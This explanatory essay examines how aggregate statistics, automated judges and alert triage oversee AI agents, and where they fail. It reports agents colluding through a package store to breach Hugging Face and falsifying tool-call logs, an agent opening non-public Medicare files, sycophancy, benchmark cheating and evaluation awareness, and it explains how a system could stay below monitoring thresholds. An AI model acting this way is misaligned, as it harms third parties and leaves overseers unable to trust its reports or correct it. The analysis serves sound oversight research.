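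People can fix most of this by reading a random sample of the baseline period before they accept it, comparing the agents with a system that they know lacks the habit, and setting limits from a standard of acceptable behaviour instead of from past counts. If they read 300 random trajectories and find nothing, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any habit that affects more than 1% of trajectories. This assumes that they would recognise the habit, but a reader may see an agent close a security warning without wondering whether the agent had read it. A habit that affects one trajectory in 10,000 would probably not appear in the sample, so the baseline can still include rare misbehaviour after careful checks.

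### A small group in a large average

Suppose 2% of the team's 50,000 daily actions are for one client, and a change in the client's systems raises the violation rate among those actions from 0.2% to 2%.

| | Actions per day | Violations before | Violations after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This client | 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 49,000 | 98 | 98 | 0.2% |
| Total | 50,000 | 100 | 118 | 0.236% |

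The client's agents now break rules ten times as often, but the team's rate has risen by less than 0.04 percentage points. The daily number of violations would exceed its upper limit of 130 on about one day in eight. An overseer who checked a few random violations from one of those days might find nothing unusual, because five out of six come from other clients.

On a chart of the client's own violations, the jump from 2 to 20 would be obvious on the first day. But more charts bring more false alarms. With 50 clients of this size and ordinary three-sigma limits, the team would get a false alarm every four or five days. If it set the alarm at ten violations from one client in a day, it would get less than one false alarm a year across all 50 charts and still notice the jump to 20 on 99.5% of days. Small changes would take longer to detect. If a client's count only doubled to four a day, it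 would take about four months to reach ten in a single day.

Choosing how to split the data is the harder problem. Ten departments, five model versions and 20 kinds of task make 1,000 combinations, each averaging 50 actions and 0.1 violations per day. A chart of any one combination would show little for weeks. The affected group may also share a feature that the log does not record, such as impossible tasks. Splitting therefore works well for detecting large changes in groups that the overseer has already thought of.

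### Acts that are wrong only in context

A client's account manager asks an agent to email the client the new price list. The agent sends a polite email with the correct prices. But at a meeting that morning, the finance director had told staff to keep the prices confidential until Friday. The trajectory contains no record of this, so the judge labels it harmless.

Human review cannot correct the judge's errors when a violation depends on facts outside the log, because a reviewer who reads the same trajectory will miss it too. Suppose 100 of the illustrative company's 40,000 daily trajectories contain a violation, and 20 of those are violations only because of facts outside the log. Reviewers who read every trajectory would find the other 80. If the judge flags 64 of those 80, the company will estimate the judge's sensitivity at 80% when it is actually 64%, and will publish a violation rate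 of 0.20% instead of 0.25%. A larger sample would make the company more confident in these figures without removing the error.

The company can fix part of this by giving the judge information it has already written down, such as a list of confidential documents, the owner of each file and the dates when nobody may change the live systems. Where the missing context is another action by the same user, summaries that join the user's sessions also help, like those Anthropic uses to detect click farms. But nobody can give the judge a record of what was said in a meeting without minutes. The company learns of violations that depend on such conversations when the finance director or the client complains, so to find them it needs a channel for complaints and someone to compare those complaints with the judge's labels.

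### Behaviour nobody counts or watches

Some behaviour never reaches the log, such as the work of a team whose server isn't connected to it. Other behaviour is logged, but nobody has defined a category for counting it. Hodoscope and Clio can help find this second kind, but only if it is common enough to form a cluster and someone recognises it as a problem.

Records kept by other people can sometimes supply the missing information. Researchers studying posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. An overseer can't rely on such records, because she would first need to know which websites to examine.

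### The Hugging Face break-in

Two incidents in 2026 show how these weaknesses combine. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, in a research environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describes what the agents did. Of tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 used a shared store of software packages as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

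OpenAI had logged most of this. The agents' messages and files, more than 70,000 of them, were still in the store when it was copied on 20 July. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and gave the investigators about 1,300 of them. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Small parts of many transcripts were missing, and in roughly 7% the agents had falsified the record of some tool calls, in small experiments meant to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 7%, unless the monitors use a different record. Despite these gaps, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity, far more than anyone would have needed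 to notice the message board.

But OpenAI wasn't monitoring most of what it logged. It already used language models to check agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests like this one. It had also switched off the safety classifiers that it uses for customers, because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. What remained was mainly conventional security monitoring of networks, accounts and servers, which raised three alarms:

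| Date | What raised the alarm | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network | Traced it to the test and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The package store had crashed after heavy use by agents | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity connected to the store | Stopped the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

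Responders knew about the message board two weeks before the attack, and an internal team had seen an agent use it as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the board existed or why it mattered. A better chart would not have changed the decision on 27 June unless it had persuaded someone to stop the test.

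All three alarms came from side effects on the company's computers, not from statistics about what the agents were saying or trying to do. Responders found the connection to Hugging Face by reading individual files, when they discovered login credentials that the agents had taken. Hugging Face, which had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

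A simple count of messages between agents could have helped. The agents were supposed to work alone, so an alert for any message between them would have needed no baseline. More than 50 agents posted over 1,000 messages within hours of the first one on 8 July, over two days before the attack began. An alert for unusual activity in the store might have failed, because the misuse had gone on for so long that software trained on the store's entries would have learned to treat it as normal. Agents had written their first file there in April and their first message on 12 May. When Wijk and colleagues inspected the millions of other entries in the part of the store that held the message board, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

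Averages also hid some of the change. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the rate of the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, had risen sharply.

The use of the board was also concentrated in certain tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

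(93 / 22) / (7 / 78) ≈ 47

Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and splitting the data by task would have pointed to this cause. But someone would first have had to think of counting messages in a package store.

Context mattered too, because a rule that checked only permissions would have passed every message. The agents wrote their messages with the same permissions they needed to install software. Even an AI reader with much more information could misjudge what it read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had submitted a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second analysis suggested that the first was, if anything, too severe, partly because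 other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to research tests. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report does not confirm the claim. The company also changed what happens after an alert, which addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than any additional monitoring does. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

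### The Medicare files

The other incident was smaller and took longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as finding no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

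OpenAI found the case by searching records of old runs, so it must have kept a record of this one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company was reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the event. OpenAI notified the Australian agency 30 days later, on 10 September. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed those 30 days to validating and investigating the facts.

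It is less clear what OpenAI was monitoring in June. Information Age's timeline shows no alarm between the agent's access and the review. Either a live monitor missed the access or no live monitor covered the run. The second seems more likely, because this was also an internal research test, and OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had largely left out such work. Australia's own systems did not raise an alarm either, and the prime minister said the investigation would examine why.

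No realistic chart of violation rates would have revealed this case. One run among billions does not noticeably change an average, and even a judge with a specificity of 99.99% would raise 100,000 false alarms in a billion harmless runs. The act also resembled the assigned work. An agent researching medical spending should visit a government statistics site, and this visit was wrong only because the files were not public. The baseline and subgroup problems may also have contributed, since OpenAI found that its models had taken unintended actions involving several Australian government sites, but the public accounts do not include the rates needed to judge this.

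A rule about sequences of actions might have worked better than a rate. Before trying the Medicare portal, the agent had failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI could have set an alert for agents that keep looking for restricted data after a site refuses them, much as auto mode stops an agent after repeated blocks. That alert might have reached a person before the agent opened the Medicare files, though perhaps only minutes before. An alert triggered by the files would have saved most of the 54 days, but only after the agent had opened them.

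## What happens when the system or its makers aim at the statistic?

An alert for agents that keep looking for restricted data works only until someone, or something in the agents' training, adjusts to it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this general problem after the British government tried to control inflation in the 1980s with targets for the money supply. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites what became known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something.

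An overseer of AI agents relies on a link between the count on her dashboard and the behaviour she cares about. Pressure on the count can break that link in three ways. Training may reward whatever lowers the count. Staff whose managers judge them by the count may try to lower it instead of improving the agents' behaviour. The agents may also behave differently when they expect someone to measure them.

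### Training on the measured quantity

Suppose the illustrative company penalises its agents during training for every false test report that the automated judge flags. Before training, the agents make 100 false reports a day and the judge catches 80. (The table leaves out false alarms, and all its figures are invented.)

| | False reports | Flagged | Judge's sensitivity | Estimate using the old sensitivity |
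|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| Agents stop making 90% of the reports the judge catches | 28 | 8 | 29% | 10 |
| Half of those reports return in wording the judge misses | 64 | 8 | 13% | 10 |

The dashboard shows a 90% improvement in both of the last two rows, but the real improvement is 72% in one and 36% in the other. Training has removed the cases that the judge was good at finding, so the old error rates no longer apply. The company can tell the two outcomes apart only if people read a new random sample of unflagged trajectories.

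OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, with ratings from ChatGPT's users instead of a judge. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

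The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. These impressions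 were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs-up ratings were among the results it compared and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. Such a model will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were valuable because they didn't depend on the ratings. However, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so this one case can't show how much weight to give such impressions.

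OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent two days monitoring early use and users' feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. Feedback also helped to expose the fault once far more people were using the model.

OpenAI now treats deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, and has committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The commitment on qualitative evidence matters most, because a sycophancy test covers only a fault OpenAI already knows about and produces another number that training could target.

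### Staff who manage the number

Staff can lower the measured violation rate without changing the agents. They can loosen the judge's instructions, filter out unfavourable trajectories or move risky work to a server that isn't logged. The public evidence on how people respond to pressure to improve a statistic is much better for hospitals than for AI companies.

From 2001, the Department of Health in England published annual star ratings of public health care organisations, each based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers risked dismissal for poor results. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports that one significant failure on a key target brought an ambulance service six penalty points, enough for a rating of zero stars.

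The reported figures improved dramatically. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. But Bevan and Hood gathered evidence from inspectors, auditors, doctors and a parliamentary committee that some of the improvement came from gaming:

| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Recorded slower responses as taking less than eight minutes |
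| See emergency patients within four hours | Left patients queueing in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the limit |
| Find emergency patients a hospital bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds |
| Shorten the wait for new eye patients | Cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target |

A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. This was visible in the distribution: the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from six minutes to nine, but in these services it spiked at eight. An overseer of agents can look for the same pattern. If managers reward teams for keeping the daily violation rate below 0.2%, an unusual number of days at 0.19% suggests that someone is adjusting the figures.

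No such check would have helped the eye patients, because the waiting times for new appointments may have been accurate. The hospital met the target by sacrificing something nobody was counting, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years, a figure that is probably an underestimate.

Bevan and Hood argue that officials who see only that an organisation has met its target can't tell whether it really succeeded. Managers at a company face the same problem if they reward teams for lowering the rate of false test reports by AI agents and the rate then halves. The agents may have become more honest, but they may also be running fewer tests or describing the results so vaguely that no statement is strictly false. Staff may also have changed what counts as a false report.

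A baseline that follows recent results also gives people a reason to hold back. Soviet planners tended to base each year's targets on the previous year's output, so factory managers had a reason not to exceed their targets by much. Similarly, a company that tightens a team's control limits after every good month gives the team a reason to avoid very good months.

The English figures still had some value. In March 2003, almost no patient in England had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital admission. In the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings, the share of those on the waiting list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could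 not say how much of the improvement was genuine. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) also describes the English gaming as well documented, and examines why gaming varied between hospitals under a similar target in New Zealand.

### Agents that expect to be measured

An agent can distort a statistic through its own behaviour, as happened when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than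 in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

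An example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same tasks would then be beyond the model's 50% horizon, exactly at it or within it, respectively.

METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any cheating it missed would count as an honest success. Undetected cheating would also count as success in a company's chart of completed tasks.

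METR found it reassuring that the model's faults were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The next major model did show fewer faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the company gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 coding tasks, taken from its employees' past work. An automated judge flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be due to chance.

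But the judge relied on each model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), which had become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that monitors are less able to detect its misbehaviour. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. The system card also reports lower monitorability without such instructions, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative.

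The judge may therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. As a hypothetical example, if it caught 80% of Sol's serious cases, its catch rate for Astra would have to be as low as 37% for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. That would be a steep fall, and Astra also did better in tests that depended on what the models did, so its behaviour has probably improved, but perhaps by less than the 53% drop in flags suggests.

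The comparison also depends on the models behaving in the simulation as they would in real work. Many models can recognise when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of trajectories and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

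Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found more evaluation awareness, with Astra mentioning being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36% of 100 runs. Apollo believes the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

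A simple formula shows how large the distortion could be. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

If Astra recognised the labelling test in 41.1% of runs and behaved perfectly in all of them, its rate of misbehaviour in the other runs would be 0.17% / 0.589, or about 0.29%. For that rate to be as high as Sol's 36%, Astra would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. It expressed awareness far less often than that, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

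Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found such a gap in six models whose internal states they could inspect. In all six, a simple mathematical measure of those states distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers would. This suggests that counting how often models mention being tested underestimates how often they recognise a test, though it doesn't prove that they act on the distinction. OpenAI similarly warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable in the chain of thought as training continues.

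Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses. The models scored a random test transcript higher than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. Because the researchers asked directly, the results show how well models can recognise tests, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues note that awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that actions in a simulation have no consequences. An overseer who knows that a model recognised a test therefore can't assume that its violation rate is higher in real use than in the test.

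Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring applied to the historical records would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion, and Bevan and Hood think he would have kept his killings below any threshold he knew about. Similarly, an AI system that can keep each act ordinary and their total within normal variation defeats oversight by aggregate statistics.

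### Statistics that are harder to aim at

An overseer can keep some measures out of training. METR praises OpenAI for not training models against their chain of thought. Such training would pressure the models to conceal their intentions. OpenAI also built some of its tests after Astra's training had ended. In one test, where the model meets a barrier such as an access error, Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI could not have targeted that test in training, so the result is better evidence than a score used to guide training.

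A measure kept out of training still loses some of its independence if people use it to choose between models. Suppose a company tests ten versions of its agent on 2,000 trajectories each, and all ten have a true violation rate of 0.5%. The versions will average ten violations each, but the lowest count of the ten will average about 5.5. If the company chose the version with the lowest count and didn't measure it again on new trajectories, it would believe the rate was 0.27%. Keeping a measure out of training may also not be enough to preserve it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's control over its chain of thought still grew during training.

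Overseers can make the remaining measures harder to predict by changing what they sample. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. The overseer can draw a random sample of finished live trajectories each day and change some of the behaviours that reviewers look for. Since the work is real, the agent can't tell from the task whether anyone will read the record. These steps have little effect on an agent that always assumes someone is watching. Changing the measures also makes it harder to follow a trend, so the overseer needs to keep a few definitions fixed, and people can learn to aim at those.

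Random audits by people can reveal problems with the figures. When auditors spot-checked 41 English hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Staff can undermine these checks, but they can also help inspectors. In the United States and Australia, employees gave inspectors a useful tip-off on almost every nursing home visit, which suggests that auditors should talk to the people who work with AI agents as well as read logs. Small audits also miss a lot of misreporting. If 3 in 41 of a company's teams misreported their figures, an auditor who checked ten teams at random would have only about a 53% chance of including one of them.

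Comparing several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20% of violations will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they will both miss 12%:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

Flagging whatever either judge flags can also nearly double the false alarms. Using judges from different companies does not guarantee independence. When Li and colleagues had six models from three companies judge one another's transcripts of real use, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least like a test. The model that produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. It is safer to combine judges that work differently or see different evidence, such as a fixed rule that checks commands, a language model that reads the whole trajectory and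 a person who reads a sample.

Finally, the overseer can measure outcomes that the agent doesn't control. In 2004/05, English hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they were seen that quickly. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the hospitals could not edit their answers. A company can rerun the tests on a separate machine instead of relying on the agent's report, or count how often its engineers have to restore deleted branches. Such outcomes often arrive late, and the agent can still influence some of them. ChatGPT's users gave their ratings freely, for example, but a flattering model could influence their ratings.

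People can also improve an outcome statistic by choosing easier cases. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that some surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients after death rates became public, although those patients had the most to gain. Agents could similarly lower their failure rate by declining difficult tasks, so an overseer who tracks failures also needs to count declined tasks.

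## How far does aggregate oversight relieve the limit on human attention?

Aggregate oversight was introduced because people were short of reading time, but they still have to read for audits, fresh samples after model updates and counts of declined tasks. Statistics save an overseer nearly all the reading if she only wants to know a rate, but much less if she wants to find every serious act. Her attention is also limited by the time she takes to react, which statistics do little to shorten, and by the need to understand the cases in front of her, which statistics don't remove.

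### Reading time

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated how long the company's employees would need just to read what their agents write. The estimate uses the average number of tokens per session and assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute (Hochstein, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, 2026). Someone in marketing and communications would need 12 hours a week, and someone in legal, policy and trust 26. Someone in engineering and research would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week, to read about 6.4 million words. Much of that text is probably code or repetition that nobody needs to read word for word, but the estimate also leaves out the time needed to judge it.

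Suppose the illustrative company has grown, and its agents now take 10 million actions a day. (The figures are still invented.) At 30 seconds per action, item review would take about 83,000 hours a day, which would require more than 10,000 people working full time. Under aggregate oversight, reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen actions at two minutes each, which takes 33 hours, and 200 alerts at 15 minutes each, which takes 50. Ten or eleven people could do these 83 hours of work, which is about a thousandth of the time item review would take.

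This saving depends on having only 200 alerts to review. Suppose that 10 of the 10 million actions are serious, and that the automated judge catches 90% of serious actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would catch nine of the ten serious actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people. To get down to 200 alerts, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000 harmless actions.

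| False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Review time | Real cases among the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,009 | 2,502 hours | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.01% | 1,009 | 252 hours | 1 in 112 |
| 0.002% | 209 | 52 hours | 1 in 23 |

Anthropic's auto mode judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At ten million calls a day, that rate would produce 40,000 false alarms. Anthropic could accept it because a blocked agent usually tries another route, and nobody has to review the block. A judge that sends every flag to a person needs a far lower false alarm rate.

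Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detectors in 2000, and the 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* still lists it among the main causes of overload.

The random sample takes the same 33 hours to review whatever the volume of traffic, and its precision hardly changes. But it would include one of the ten serious acts only about once in 1,000 days, so reviewers have to rely on the alerts to find them, and the number of alerts grows with traffic. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.002% and assumes one serious act per million actions.

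| Actions per day | Serious acts | Reading the random sample | Reading the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 33 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 million | 10 | 33 hours | 52 hours |
| 100 million | 100 | 33 hours | about 520 hours |

Estimating a rate therefore takes about the same amount of human attention at any volume of traffic, while the attention needed to find every serious act grows in proportion to the traffic. The company can keep that second workload steady only if its judge's false-alarm rate falls as fast as its traffic grows.

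Even then, the judge misses one serious act in ten. At 10 million actions a day, that is one missed act among nearly 10 million unflagged actions. Reviewers reading unflagged actions at random, at 30 seconds each, would need about 83,000 hours on average to find one, as long as it would take to read a whole day's traffic. The company can easily measure how many alerts are false, since people read them, but measuring the judge's sensitivity to very rare acts by random sampling would take an impractical amount of reading.

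### Alert fatigue

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, already handle alerts in these numbers. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe alert fatigue as a state in which false alerts overwhelm analysts, who then tend to miss real attacks. They collected alerts from one company's network for a week, during which they also simulated an attack. One of the company's several detection systems produced 15,060 alerts from just six rules, or about 2,150 a day. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts would take about 540 hours.

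Most such alerts are false. The title of a 2022 qualitative study of analysts' views by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic begins "99% false positives". That figure is not an industry average, but Uetz and colleagues also write that only a small fraction of alerts point to an attack.

Analysts who can't keep up leave alerts unread, so the survey on alert screening counts the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, among its measures of fatigue. If the illustrative company gets 10,009 alerts a day but has staff for only 200, its uninvestigated rate is 98%. Reading alerts in random order, its reviewers would open a real case about once every five or six days, although the judge flags nine a day. They may also fail to recognise a case when they open it. The share of serious acts that people actually catch is

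share caught = judge's sensitivity × share of alerts read × share of real cases the reader recognises

If readers recognise 80% of the real cases they open, the company catches 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8, or about 1.4% of serious acts. With a false-alarm rate of 0.002% and enough staff to read every alert, it would catch 72%. Readers probably also recognise a smaller share of real cases as false alarms increase, much as approval fatigue affected the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment.

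Reading the alerts in a better order can raise the second factor without more staff. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, which combines weak signals about the same computer or user. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in one day suggest an infection. The researchers scored an alert higher if its rule was more severe, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occurred close together, if that kind of alert was rare, or if it did not recur at regular intervals.

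Across eight datasets, a random true alert scored higher than a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when ranking by severity alone and 50% with no ranking. If the same figures held for the illustrative company's 10,000 false alarms, the average true alert would have about 800 false ones ahead of it, compared with 2,800 when ranking by severity and 5,000 with no ranking. Some true alerts would be near the top, but staff who read 200 alerts a day would still miss many.

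The results may also be worse in practice. The datasets came from one company and four testbeds, and the averages don't show the variation between them. Several organisations have reported large gains from the method, including an 80% cut in alerts, but Uetz and colleagues treat those reports as anecdotal. It is also easy to cut alerts by discarding real ones.

An overseer of agents could use the same idea to rank trajectories by the number and variety of alerts they trigger. An agent that searches for login details, meets a refusal and then writes to an outside website produces three weak signals that together deserve a person's attention. But an agent that deletes a customer's database with one command may trigger only a single alert. This ranking would put that alert low on the list, and only its severity or rarity could bring it to the top.

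Staff can also reduce false alarms by excluding a particular source from a rule. Such exclusions tend to build up and stay in place, according to the full title of *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules. Suppose the company excludes a test server because agents delete files there all day. If a team later moves customers' data onto that server, the dashboard will still show fewer false alarms, but staff won't be alerted when agents delete that data.

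### The cost of monitoring

Monitoring agents takes more than reviewers' time. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is building the means to monitor them. They give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. The bank has to log what the agents do, run automated checks on it in real time and pay people to review the results. Srikumar and Nguyen expect that logging every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents will become impractically expensive.

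Srikumar and Nguyen give no figure for logging, and storage alone may not be the obstacle. If each of the illustrative company's actions took up 10 kilobytes, a day's log would be 100 gigabytes, which most companies could afford to keep. Full reasoning and copies of every file an agent opens would take more space, and processing and searching it all would also cost money. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that the data is spread across several organisations that don't share it, which may be the more serious difficulty.

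To reduce spending, they mention logging only a sample, as network security does when it records, for example, one packet of data in 1,000. The illustrative company would still keep 10,000 actions a day, enough to estimate common rates well. But with ten serious acts a day, the log would contain one of them only about every 100 days. Investigators could not reconstruct the others, and sampling single actions would also break up the trajectories. A company that wants to find rare acts has to log nearly everything in the places where they could happen, even if people read very little of it.

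For real-time checks, Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for violations of Anthropic's policies. The classifiers first increased the compute needed to run the model by 23%. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the light check flags. This reduces sensitivity, because the second check isn't run on violations that the first one misses.

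A cheaper check can cost more overall if it sends more alerts to people. Suppose the illustrative company spends $50,000 a day on running its agents and $60 an hour on reviewers. A check that adds 23% costs $11,500 a day, and one that adds 1% costs $500. But reviewing 10,009 alerts costs about $150,000 a day, compared with about $3,100 for 209. If only the more expensive check were precise enough to produce the shorter list, spending the extra $11,000 a day on it would save about $147,000 a day in review.

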